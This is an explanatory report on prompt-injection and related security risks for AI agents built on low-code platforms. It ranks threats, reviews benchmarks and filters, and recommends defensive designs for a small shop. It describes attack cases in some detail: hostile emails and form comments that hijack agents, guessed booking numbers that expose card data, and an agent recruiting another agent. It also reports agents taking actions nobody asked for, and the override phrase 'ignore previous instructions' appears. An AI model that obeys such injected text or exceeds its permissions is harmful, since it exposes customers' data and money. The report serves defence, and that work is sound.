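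None of these studies would have found most of the attacks demonstrated on agent-building platforms. A comment in a lead form goes into a private database, where a search of the public web can't find it. The web searches also relied heavily on known phrases, such as orders to ignore previous instructions, and a hostile email worded as a normal business request may contain none of them. Microsoft's search for invisible characters would have missed any injection in plain text. The studies are good evidence that criminals haven't filled the web with working injections, but they don't measure attacks on company inboxes and forms.

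In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were also developing tools for attacking agents this way.

The most recent live case came from an established supplier. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba's official tool for managing cloud services returned error messages containing requests for AI agents to supply the computer's login name, its internet address and their own instructions. Alibaba described this as a measure against automated abuse and promised to stop. There is no sign that any agent complied. The developer who reported the requests noticed them because he read the error messages, which someone who builds agents from menus may never see.

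As of December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed that an outsider caused a loss through an agent an employee built on one of these platforms. The Indian thefts and an incident at Meta don't qualify. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, a Meta employee followed an agent's bad advice and exposed sensitive data to colleagues for over two hours. No outsider was involved, and Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data.

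The evidence suggests that stolen keys and tokens have done more documented harm than prompt injection. The evidence that exposed servers have also done more is weaker, because most of their victims are unnamed. Malicious add-ons are also a proven threat, though nobody knows how many people they harmed.

### Why the record is skewed

Security companies tend to look for problems their products address. Rein Security, for example, attacked a large retailer's shopping assistant in a project intended to show that filters on a model's input and output aren't enough, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain*. A company with that aim has little reason to publish a test in which the filters worked.

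The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* describes a similar case. Codewall, which sells automated security testing, used SQL injection to get into the database behind McKinsey's internal assistant, a different system from the customer-service agent that Zenity copied. An independent analyst thought Codewall had probably found a serious flaw but had blurred the difference between having access to data and taking it.

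Such demonstrations appear often. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four in about ten days in July. The count reflects how hard researchers are working on agents, but it is weak evidence of how hard criminals are working on them.

Attacks on servers are easier for researchers to count than hostile messages to agents, which explains some of the gap between the two threats in the record. Decoy servers log every attempt automatically, but a decoy agent with an inbox would be harder to run, because someone would have to separate the hostile messages from ordinary enquiries.

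Victims may also lack the records they need. Investigators could date the Drift thieves' queries, but a successful prompt injection may leave only ordinary-looking emails. To recognise the theft, the shop would need a log of what the agent read, which tools it used and what it sent. An attacker who changes the agent's instructions directly may leave even less evidence. The Decoder notes that altered prompts don't leave the traces investigators usually look for.

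Email providers have only recently begun to look for these messages. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced a filter for instructions aimed at AI assistants, for customers on certain plans only. Zenity had attacked a Copilot Studio agent by email more than a year earlier. Attacks by criminals who copied the method in the meantime could easily have gone uncounted.

Incidents are also sometimes overcounted, as when the OECD's incident monitor listed Capsule's tests as actual harm. But missing logs are probably the larger problem. They could hide many small thefts, though they are less likely to hide a large wave of thefts, because thieves who take data in bulk often reveal themselves when they try to sell it or demand a ransom.

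### How the order changes with the deployment

#### An internal assistant

Suppose the shop's staff use an assistant on a hosted platform to search company files and email. Token theft remains the main threat, because a token stolen from a supplier exposes the same files without anyone touching the assistant. Exposed servers drop off the list, since the vendor runs the server. Prompt injection moves to second if the assistant reads email or enquiries from outside, as the Agentforce attacks showed, but falls to last if it reads only the staff handbook. Login flaws and forged links come next, especially for employees who have connected many services, and add-ons matter only if someone installs them.

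#### A public customer agent

For the shop's support agent, the most pressing attacks are prompt injection and ordinary requests that exploit overly broad permissions. Any visitor can try both for free, and Tenable's travel agent revealed card details without any trick. The weak point may also be somewhere the owner doesn't expect. The retailer's assistant that Rein Security tested checked messages in its chat window more strictly than text in its search box, so the researchers used the search box.

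This ranking gives more weight to an attack's ease and reach than to its observed use. Someone who ranked only by recorded attacks would put token theft first, and could cite Drift, which was also a customer chat agent. The owner can reduce both risks by limiting what the agent's connection can access. If it covers only the delivery status of orders, neither a hostile email nor a stolen token will expose card numbers through it.

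#### A self-hosted automation server

On a server that runs n8n or Langflow, the most pressing attacks are those on the server itself, followed by theft of its keys and then attacks through add-ons. Prompt injection usually comes fourth, but it ranks higher when there is a flaw like the later one in Flowise, which let an outsider do as much by submitting text as by breaking into the server.

If the shop's support agent runs on such a server, the owner faces threats to both the agent and the server. She should deal with the server first, because whoever controls it also controls the agent.

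## What platforms and administrators can do, and how well filters work

The shop's owner cannot retrain the model behind her agent or change how the platform passes text to it, because the vendor controls both. In a larger company, an administrator also controls settings that builders can't change, such as which connectors they may use. A builder with default settings usually has two protections against prompt injection: the model's training and a filter that scans text for hostile instructions.

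### How often trained models still obey a stranger

Model developers attack their own models and train them to resist the attacks that work. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to carry out such attacks, because its existing methods couldn't keep up and its newest models already scored near the maximum on the common tests.

Much of the newest independent evidence comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests models and runs public contests to break them. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results Anthropic published in July on a prompt injection benchmark that The Decoder identifies as Gray Swan's. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports newer results, and Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers a contest in November. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests agents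 on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio.

| Test in 2026 | Attempts allowed | Could attackers adapt? | A strong result | A weak result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection benchmark, July | 15 | Apparently not; contests supply the attacks | Claude Opus 5, 2.0% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 20.0% |
| Injection benchmark, late 2026 | 15 | Apparently not | Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3% | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3% |
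| PromptArmor's office tasks, November | 5 | Apparently not; a program generated the attacks | Gemini 4 Carbon, 2.4% | Grok 4.5, 91.4% |
| Gray Swan's contest, November | Rate for one attempt | Yes | GPT-6.1 Terra, 0.3% | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 11.4% |

Some models are much easier to hijack than others. On the newer benchmark, attackers hijacked Nemotron about 40 times as often as they did Gemini 4 Argon. If a platform offers a choice of models, an administrator can reduce the risk considerably by limiting builders to the ones that better resist attack.

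But a good score on one test may not carry over to another. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts in July, but in 10.0% within five attempts on PromptArmor's tasks, possibly because long office tasks are harder to protect. PromptArmor, which sells AI security, calls its benchmark the only known one to break Gemini 4 Carbon, but iAfrica reports a rate of 2.5% for that model on Gray Swan's benchmark. PromptArmor's own 2.4% has a margin of error of 2.2 points, so the top places in its ranking are far from certain.

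The November contest is the best evidence on attackers who adapt. Its 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% broke a model. That figure includes both jailbreaks and prompt injections, so it isn't an injection rate. Participants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each, yet nearly three-quarters never broke a model, which suggests that skill still matters. In an earlier contest devoted to indirect injection, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that at least one attack succeeded against each model.

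Vendors' own figures need more care. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October scores for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. The model therefore failed almost 300 times as often when the attack arrived in outside content, which is how most attacks would reach the shop's support agent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model.

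Buyers also can't easily compare vendors using the vendors' own reports. In mid-2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published injection results for four kinds of use, OpenAI published a single score for one, and Google published none.

These rates are still much better than results from a year earlier. In October 2025, researchers who tested published defences reported that attackers who adapted to each one could get past most of them.

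However, training a model on more attacks doesn't always protect it better. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test of two automated attack tools on the same small model. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other found 4,282. The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection, then tried three new attacks on 40 tasks. At worst, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 tasks and the other copy in 11. The researchers partly blame repetition, because a tool that finds a successful trick tends to reword it thousands of times. The test is small, but the larger collection also did worse in three of the four setups. A vendor's claim that its agent has faced thousands of attacks therefore means little unless the attacks were different from one another.

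### When an attacker can keep trying

Sending email is free, so a low success rate per attempt protects the shop less than it seems to. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 1% per attempt, that chance is about 14% for 15 attempts, 63% for 100, and 95% for 300.

Real attempts aren't independent in this way. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat and Schneier report rates for several numbers of attempts, which makes it possible to check the formula:

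| Model | Success at one attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The measured rate is lower every time. A one-attempt rate is an average over many tasks and attacks, and repeating an attack that can't work doesn't help. In an extreme case, an average of 1% could come from 100 tasks, with attacks always succeeding on one and never on the other 99. An attacker would then succeed at one task in 100 no matter how often they tried.

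The formula's result can also be too low if the attacker learns from each failure. Zenity's first two emails to its copy of McKinsey's agent revealed the names of the data and tools that its later emails asked for. Help Net Security reports that ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against agents trained by a newer method called PIPETTE. Attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks, though the researchers had picked those tasks as known weak spots.

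An attacker who finds wording that works on one company's agent can also send it to every business with the same platform and model, where it is more likely to succeed. Some of these attacks will work on other models too. Zou put the share at 15–50% in an older talk, *Current State of AI Agent Security*.

### What filters add

A filter is separate from the agent's model and checks text before the model reads it, or checks the model's output before it leaves the system. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists Microsoft's versions, which include a detector called Prompt Shields and a technique called spotlighting that sets outside text apart from the builder's instructions.

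In these cases, filters helped but did not always stop attacks. Zenity's original emails stopped working after Microsoft's first fix, so a criminal who copied them word for word would have failed. But Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged ShareLeak without stopping the email, and ServiceNow's protection was on while one agent recruited another. In a rare measurement of the benefit, reported by VentureBeat, safeguards reduced the success rate after 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 from 78.6% to 57.1%, so an attacker who made that many attempts would still have succeeded more often than not.

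A stricter filter can stop the agent from doing its job. When PromptGuard, a detector, finds something suspicious, it throws out the whole email or document, including the data the agent needs. In one test that Help Net Security describes, PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE, but the agent finished the user's task only 16.19% of the time.

When few emails are hostile, even a fairly accurate filter would mostly flag innocent customers. If the shop gets 10,000 emails, ten of them hostile, a filter that catches 90% of hostile emails and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones would flag nine attacks and about 100 genuine enquiries. The owner would have to read them all, and after a few weeks she might well start approving them without looking.

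Companies can buy extra filters. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Agent Security for Low-Code/No-Code Platforms* describes one that works with agents on platforms including Copilot Studio. It looks for attempts to extract a list of the agent's tools, call a tool by name, or alter the agent's memory. It might have caught Tenable's researchers when they tricked the travel agent into listing its tools, but probably not when they simply asked for three bookings. If an administrator switches on the protection without specifying the agent's framework, the product silently drops its pattern-based checks and uses only the model-based ones.

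### Controls that don't depend on the model

An administrator can also restrict what an agent is able to do, whatever text it receives.

#### Connectors and logins

Microsoft lets administrators block connectors, or sort them into groups and forbid agents from combining connectors from different groups. These controls could stop an employee from linking the customer database to a private Gmail account. They wouldn't necessarily have stopped the attack on the copy of McKinsey's agent, because a company would probably put both Salesforce and its own Outlook mail in the group for business use. The controls restrict which services an agent can use together, regardless of who wrote the text that the agent reads.

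According to Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks*, a security vendor's rating of the platform, these connector rules have no effect until an administrator sets them. The rating also recommends allowing the email connector to write only to colleagues when an agent reads outsiders' text. This restriction would have stopped both Zenity's attack and ShareLeak, but it wouldn't work for the shop, which has to answer its customers.

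Requiring a login keeps strangers away from an agent meant for employees, but Copilot Studio doesn't make it mandatory for web chat. A chat login would not have stopped ShareLeak, which came through a public SharePoint form, although Adversa AI presents one as protection against that route. An administrator has to check every way into an agent, including its forms and mailboxes.

Adversa AI also recommends switching off the action that calls web addresses in agents that don't need it. In 2024, an attacker with an account could have used that action to reach Microsoft's internal systems through a redirect. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

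#### Registers, identities and logs

A register such as Microsoft's Agent 365 can show an administrator that an agent exists and who owns it. The register doesn't prevent attacks by itself, but administrators need to know about an agent before they can restrict or retire it. A register would have helped with the trade fair agent, which kept responding to a forgotten form.

Giving each agent its own identity, as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID does in preview, has a more direct effect. The agent can have fewer permissions than its builder, and an administrator can cut it off without locking the builder out of her email. Its actions also appear in the records under its own name, so investigators can tell them from the builder's.

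Copilot Studio logs what administrators, builders and users do, and stores transcripts of conversations. Logs are much more useful when software monitors them. Adversa AI suggests an alert for an agent that reads many records and then sends an email, as happened in both Zenity's attack and ShareLeak. The alert might arrive too late to stop the first email, but one email could carry only a small part of a large database, so stopping the agent at that point could protect most of the data.

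#### Checks before a tool runs

Copilot Studio can also send an action to an outside security service to be checked before the agent carries it out. The service can use another model to judge whether the action looks suspicious, but a clever attacker may mislead that model too. A fixed rule, such as a limit of one customer record per email, applies however persuasive the attacker's email is.

This outside check is off by default, and the company needs a security provider to run it. The main defaults on three of the platforms compare as follows:

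| Platform | On by default | Off, or available only to some customers |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio | Injection filter, logs | Connector rules, mandatory login for web chat, outside checks on actions |
| Agentforce | Trusted-address list, approval for emails, Slack posts and changes to contact details | Masking of sensitive data, injection detector (in beta) |
| ChatGPT Workspace Agents | Approval for actions that write something | Agents' full configurations and run records, for Enterprise and Edu customers |

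Salesforce adopted some of its defaults only after researchers had demonstrated attacks. For a builder with no administrator, Salesforce's and OpenAI's defaults give more protection against unwanted emails than Microsoft's, because Copilot Studio agents that start by themselves can act without approval for each step. But an agent that needs a person's approval for every reply can't answer customers overnight, so many owners would probably switch approval off.

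### Designs that keep text from choosing actions

Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich proposed a stricter approach in 2025, called CaMeL. It splits the work between two models and a piece of ordinary software. In the shop, it could work like this:

1. A model that sees only the owner's instructions, and never the customer's email, writes a fixed plan: find the order number in the email, look up that order, and send its delivery date to the customer.
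2. Another model reads the email. It has no tools and can only hand back the order number.
3. Ordinary software carries out the plan. It keeps track of where each piece of data came from and checks it against fixed rules before every action.

A stranger can still send an email asking for all recent orders, but the plan has no step for fetching them, and the model that reads the email can't call the database. The stranger's text can only fill gaps in a fixed plan, as with the parameterised queries that protect databases from SQL injection.

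The stranger can still fill a gap with a harmful value, such as another customer's order number, so the software also needs a rule that an order's details may go only to the address on that order. Tenable's travel agent would have had the same problem, because the company's researchers used only guessed booking numbers.

The design suits tasks with predictable steps. If the owner wants the agent to do whatever each customer reasonably asks, the customer's email has to influence the plan, which removes much of the protection. Someone must also write the rules, which is harder than describing a job in ordinary language.

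Microsoft has developed a related design called FIDES. According to PYMNTS, it uses information flow control to block indirect injection by fixed rules, tracking where data came from and restricting where it may go. After ShareLeak, builders shouldn't assume that their Copilot Studio agents work this way.

### What OWASP and governments ask for

Security teams use OWASP's top ten for agentic applications as a checklist of risks, though it has no legal force. The first risk is goal hijack, in which an attacker changes what an agent is trying to do. The list also covers tool misuse, abuse of identities and privileges, unexpected code execution and weaknesses in the supply chain. To follow it in practice, platforms have to check the add-ons they distribute, separate agents' permissions and isolate the code that agents run. Deployers have to give each agent only the tools and access that its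 job requires.

In their joint guidance, CISA and its partner agencies raise the same concern about privileges as OWASP. David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the more demanding advice to design for the worst case.

Governments have also supported testing models. The AI centre at NIST, the US standards institute, published a paper with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several laboratories, based on a large public contest in hijacking agents. An administrator can use results like these to choose a model, but not to find out whether an employee has given the agent access to too many records.

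### Scanners that need code

*AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a free tool that checks agents automatically, using 57 rules that cover all ten of OWASP's categories. The tool reads an agent's code and settings, including the files that connect it to tool servers, without running the agent. It looks for problems such as exposed keys or a tool that passes a visitor's text to a dangerous operation. In the researchers' own test, it found 40 of 42 known flaws and raised six false alarms. Semgrep, a general code scanner, found ten of the flaws.

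Agent Audit did much worse in a test by competitors. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that maps the possible routes from an outsider's text to a dangerous action, then runs the agent to test whether an attack along each route works. On Langflow, it found 11 flaws, while Agent Audit found none that proved real. Lv and colleagues had an obvious interest in that result, but there is a good reason for the gap. A tool that only reads code can't determine whether a model would ever reach the faulty part, or whether another safeguard would block the attack first.

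Neither tool is much use to most builders on these platforms. Agent Audit mainly analyzes Python and runs only a simple pattern search on JavaScript and TypeScript. The shop owner's relative could scan his copy of Langflow, which is written in Python, but n8n is written mostly in TypeScript. The marketing employee who assembles an agent in Copilot Studio never sees any code to scan. Even if the code were flawless, her login could still give the agent access to every customer's data. The vendor should scan its own code, but only someone who knows what the agent is for can check whether the employee's permissions are appropriate.

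### Central approval and building out of sight

A company could require its security team to approve every agent before launch. The team could then catch any agent that can read customer records, receive messages from strangers and reply to them, and could refuse builders who ask for more access than they need. An agent with an approved owner is also less likely to be forgotten.

The usual objection to strict approval is that employees won't wait for it. If approval takes six weeks and the trade fair is two weeks away, the marketing employee may build her agent on a personal account or ask a chatbot for a script. The company then has the same risk without the platform's logs, connector rules or filter. Microsoft's survey of security leaders is some evidence that employees use unsanctioned agents, but it doesn't show that strict approval was the cause.

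Reviewing workflows also takes a lot of time. The company in Finzi's example has more than 3,000 of them. At an hour each, one person working full time would need about a year and a half to review them all once, and later changes would require further reviews.

I think the objection is strong against requiring approval for every agent, but weak against requiring it only for the few that strangers can reach. Those few account for most of the risk from outsiders, and the team could review each one properly, then again whenever its connectors change. The platform could automatically restrict the rest, with connectors blocked by default and no email to outside addresses. An employee could publish an assistant for the staff handbook the same afternoon. The trade fair agent would have to wait until someone had checked which customer records its login could open, and the company would need to keep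 that wait to a day or two.

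## What a non-specialist builder can do

A builder decides whose text the agent reads, which records it can open and what it can do with them. Making these decisions before launch takes little time and gives more protection than anything she can add later.

The quickest precaution is to block outsiders from agents that only staff use. In a few minutes, the shop's owner can require a company login for a staff assistant and disconnect it from the public inbox. She should also list every source the agent reads and who can write to it, because a login doesn't stop strangers from reaching the agent through those sources. The Agentforce attacks all reached employee-only agents through records that strangers had filled in.

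### Meta's Rule of Two

For agents that do need to hear from strangers, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

- It processes input from people it can't trust.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

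The test resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third property also covers actions that can do harm without sending any data out, such as cancelling an order. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) calls the test the best practical advice available while no defence against prompt injection is reliable.

The shop's support agent has all three properties. The owner could remove any one of them:

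| Property removed | How the agent would work | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It answers only a list of known wholesale customers | Help for everyone else |
| Private data | It answers only from the returns policy and delivery times | Answers about particular orders |
| Outward action | It drafts replies, and the owner reads and sends them | Replies at night |

The first option is the weakest, because a criminal may be able to forge a known customer's address or take over their mailbox.

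Meta allows an agent to have all three properties if a person approves its actions or if they can be checked in another reliable way. The agent can also start a new session, in which the model no longer has the untrusted text. A third option is a one-way switch. For example, the shop's agent could read suppliers' websites, then lose its ability to send anything before it opens the sales records. It must not regain that ability in the same session, because a supplier's page may have contained hidden instructions.

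*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) extends the same reasoning to teams of agents, like those in the ServiceNow attack. Each property stays with the session even after the agent loses the access that introduced it, and passes to any agent that takes over part of the work.

An agent can pass the test and still be unsafe. Willison later objected that an agent that takes untrusted input and can change something can do harm even without private data. An agent that reads public comments and posts on the shop's page would pass, but a stranger might get it to announce a false product recall. Meta warns that the rule doesn't replace narrow permissions, and that a design can still fail if people approve actions without checking them.

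### Three designs for menu-based tools

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably safe with current models. They recommend agents that do one narrow job and are built so that untrusted text they read can't trigger a harmful action. In three of their six designs, including the one behind CaMeL, a model makes a plan and extra software holds it to that plan. Someone who works with menus and a workflow editor could build the other three.

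#### Choosing from a fixed list

In the action-selector pattern, the model only matches a request to an action on a fixed list. A shop's list might include sending customers a link to their last order and directing them to the page for changing a password. The platform carries out the chosen action and shows the customer the result without returning it to the model. At worst, a hostile message can make the model choose the wrong action, so the builder has to make sure every action is safe. The agent can't help with requests the builder didn't foresee.

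In Copilot Studio, each item could be a rule-based workflow, which Microsoft's *Copilot Studio Tools* recommends for business logic that must give consistent results.

#### Removing the message before answering

The context-minimization pattern uses two model steps. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a price and adds an instruction to offer a large discount. The first step turns the message into a database search. The platform then removes the message, and the second step writes the answer from the search results alone. The second step can't follow the discount instruction because it doesn't receive the customer's message.

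This works only if the first step can't pass the instruction on. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends fixed formats between steps, such as a list of permitted values. If the shop's first step can return only an eight-digit order number, it can't pass on a written instruction. As with CaMeL, the lookup still has to check whose order it is. The answer also won't cover anything else the customer mentioned, such as a second question.

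OpenAI also advises against putting untrusted text in an agent's instructions, where that text has the most influence. A builder can easily do this by accident, for example by inserting a form's comments field into the instructions box to give the agent the customer's message.

#### Reading each document separately

The map-reduce pattern suits large numbers of similar documents. If the trade fair form brings in 300 registrations, a separate model run could read each one and return only "customer", "supplier" or "other". An ordinary workflow would then sort and count them. Someone who hides instructions in a registration can make the model misclassify it, but can't affect the other 299. This takes 300 model runs instead of one, and no run can compare two registrations.

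### The travel agent rebuilt

Tenable's travel agent gave strangers' card details to anyone who typed a booking number, and it let a customer set the price of a trip to $0. Tenable recommends listing the systems an agent can reach, separating sensitive data, limiting edits to particular fields, and monitoring both requests and actions. These are sensible steps, but none of them establishes whose booking the agent is about to show. A safer version could make five changes:

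| Change | Attack it stops | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The login identifies the customer | Claiming in the chat to be someone else | Customers must sign in first |
| A fixed query returns only that customer's bookings | Asking for bookings 23 to 25 | Nobody can check a relative's booking |
| Card details are in a system the agent can't open | Getting card numbers through the chat | Customers change their card on another page |
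| The agent can edit dates and guest numbers, but not prices | Setting the price to $0 | Staff must handle discounts |
| An employee approves refunds | Talking the agent into a refund | Refunds wait for office hours |

#### Identity and lookup

The customer signs in on the company's website, which passes her identity to the platform. She can type any name in the chat, but the agent doesn't use it to find bookings.

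In Copilot Studio, the model fills in all of a tool's required inputs by default, according to a Microsoft tutorial, so it could take a customer's identity from the chat. The builder has to change this setting. According to Microsoft's *Add Copilot Studio workflows as tools to agents*, the builder can choose "Custom value" and enter a fixed value or a variable instead. Here, the variable would be the signed-in customer's email address.

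The lookup is a rule-based workflow with that variable as its only input. If the customer asks for bookings 23 to 25, the model may run the workflow three times, but it will get her own bookings each time. The workflow may still use an account that can open every booking, but neither the customer nor the model can any longer choose whose bookings it fetches.

Edits need the same check. Without it, a customer who can't see booking 24 might still be able to change its dates. The editing workflow should look for the booking among the signed-in customer's bookings and stop if it isn't there.

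#### Edits and refunds

The editing workflow accepts a booking, new dates and the number of guests. It has no input for a price, so the model can't supply one, however persuasive the customer is. The workflow calculates the new price from a price list that the agent's account can read but not change. It then shows the customer the old and new dates and the new price, and waits for her to press a button.

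The button also protects her from third parties. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a hotel's description could contain an instruction to book the expensive suite even if the customer wanted a simple room. An agent that reads such a description may propose a change she never requested, but she can refuse it.

The agent can submit a refund request but has no tool for issuing a refund. The employee who approves or rejects the request sees the booking, the amount and the reason. The payment system returns money only to the card used to pay for the trip.

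#### What remains possible

The rebuilt agent still has all three of Meta's properties, because it reads customers' messages, opens private bookings and changes dates. It relies on the exception for reliable checks, and the fixed workflows provide those checks. In addition, a customer who misleads the agent can get only her own data, because the session contains nobody else's.

Some attacks would still work. The agent might list its tools for anyone who words the request cleverly, though the list would now be of little use. It might promise a discount that the company then has to refuse. A thief with a customer's password could see that customer's bookings, as on any website. Nobody has tested this version, but its limits on records and prices don't depend on the model resisting an attack.

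Connecting the website's login to the chat is probably the hardest step. A company that can't do this could have a workflow send booking details only to the email address already stored with the booking. A stranger who guesses a booking number then receives nothing, though the real customer may get an unexpected email. This would also suit the shop, whose customers write by email and may not have a login. The shop would have to fix the recipient in the workflow so that the model can't change it.

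### How well people check an agent's actions

People who approve many requests soon stop reading them, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Requiring approval for everything is therefore a poor substitute for this redesign.

The largest test is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with a programming agent and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

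Anthropic used these results to justify replacing human approval with an automated check, which caught 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in a practice environment, so they had less to lose than a shop owner approving a refund from her own account. Those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. But even early on, while they were still fairly fresh, roughly five in six testers approved a dangerous command.

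In normal use, people approved 97% of the agent's requests to run a command or make a change, but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed. Most of the commands were probably harmless, and rejecting a plan may be a matter of taste. The difference still suggests that people pay more attention to an occasional question about what the agent will do than to frequent, small technical ones.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request didn't explain what the action would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a need to keep working, so vendors shouldn't treat it as a sign of growing trust.

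#### People without a software background

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people more like the builders on these platforms. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of those actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

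Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven unrequested actions. In a second group, a model reviewed the actions first and passed all seven on to the participants, who still approved 46% of them. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, mostly because people said yes when the agent asked.

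The agent in this test was overeager, and no attacker was involved. Some participants may have been happy to have travel insurance, and nobody risked real money. Yan also added people to the third group after the initial random assignment, which makes the comparison between groups less certain. The most useful finding for a builder is that "ask" often ended in approval, while "never" always blocked the action. She should remove any ability the agent has no reason to use.

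#### What the approval screen should show

An agent's request for approval can look harmless because the problem arose several steps earlier. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but a hostile note makes the agent copy full invoice rows into the report. When the agent asks to send the report, both the file name and the recipient look right.

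The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's rules. Four groups saw different screens:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original rule and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
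| The same facts, with the overall effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last step, stating the effect, may also have helped, but the study was too small to be sure. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests, so approval shouldn't be the only safeguard for anything a company can't risk losing.

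#### Which actions merit approval

Approval is most useful for actions that are rare, hard to undo, and easy for the approver to understand. The shop might divide its agent's actions like this:

| Let the agent do it | Ask a person first | Remove the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Look up one order through a fixed query | Pay a refund | Change the account that receives payments |
| Send an order's status to the address on that order | Write to an address not on the order | Export or delete many records |
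| Save a draft | Publish something in the shop's name | Change its own permissions or approval settings |

The owner may then have two or three decisions a day instead of 50. Each request should show the amount or data involved, the recipient, the customer's original message, and whether she can undo the action. Someone other than the person who made the request must approve it. In the BodySnatcher attack on ServiceNow, the attacker could approve the agent's changes himself.

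### Running the agent

#### Accounts and hosting

The agent should have its own account, with access only to what its job requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) states that a valid login doesn't determine what an agent is authorised to do. For the shop, the account might allow access to delivery status but not the full customer list.

Some Copilot Studio triggers work only with the login of the agent's author. The owner may be able to get around this by signing in to the separate account before building the agent, though she might have to pay for another licence.

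Most small organisations should use a hosted service. Self-hosting makes sense only if a named person will install urgent updates within a day, even during holidays. That person should change the default password before putting the server online and keep the agent's editor and control panel off the public internet. Only pages that customers use, such as forms, need to be public.

#### Add-ons and model keys

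Installing an add-on means trusting its supplier, so the owner should install only what the agent needs and remove what it no longer uses. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) examines add-ons from ClawHub that are harmless alone but insecure together. For instance, an agent with one add-on that reads customer files and another that posts text to a website could publish a customer's address. The owner should repeat the Rule of Two test after each installation, because checking each add-on separately can miss such combinations.

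A builder who pays for a model directly should give each agent its own API key with a monthly spending limit. An agent that normally costs $20 a month could have a limit of $50. The limit has to stop further use, since a warning may come too late. Prepaid credit without automatic top-up has much the same effect. But the agent will also stop in an unusually busy month.

#### A short test before launch

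An hour of testing can reveal the worst mistakes. The owner should use invented customers and send the messages the way a stranger would, through the real form, inbox or chat. She could try to:

- see another customer's order by giving its number
- get a list of recent orders
- have the reply go to a different address
- change a price or obtain a refund
- give the agent an order through a comments field or an attachment

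After each attempt, she should check the agent's log and the records, because an agent may refuse in the chat after it has already made the change.

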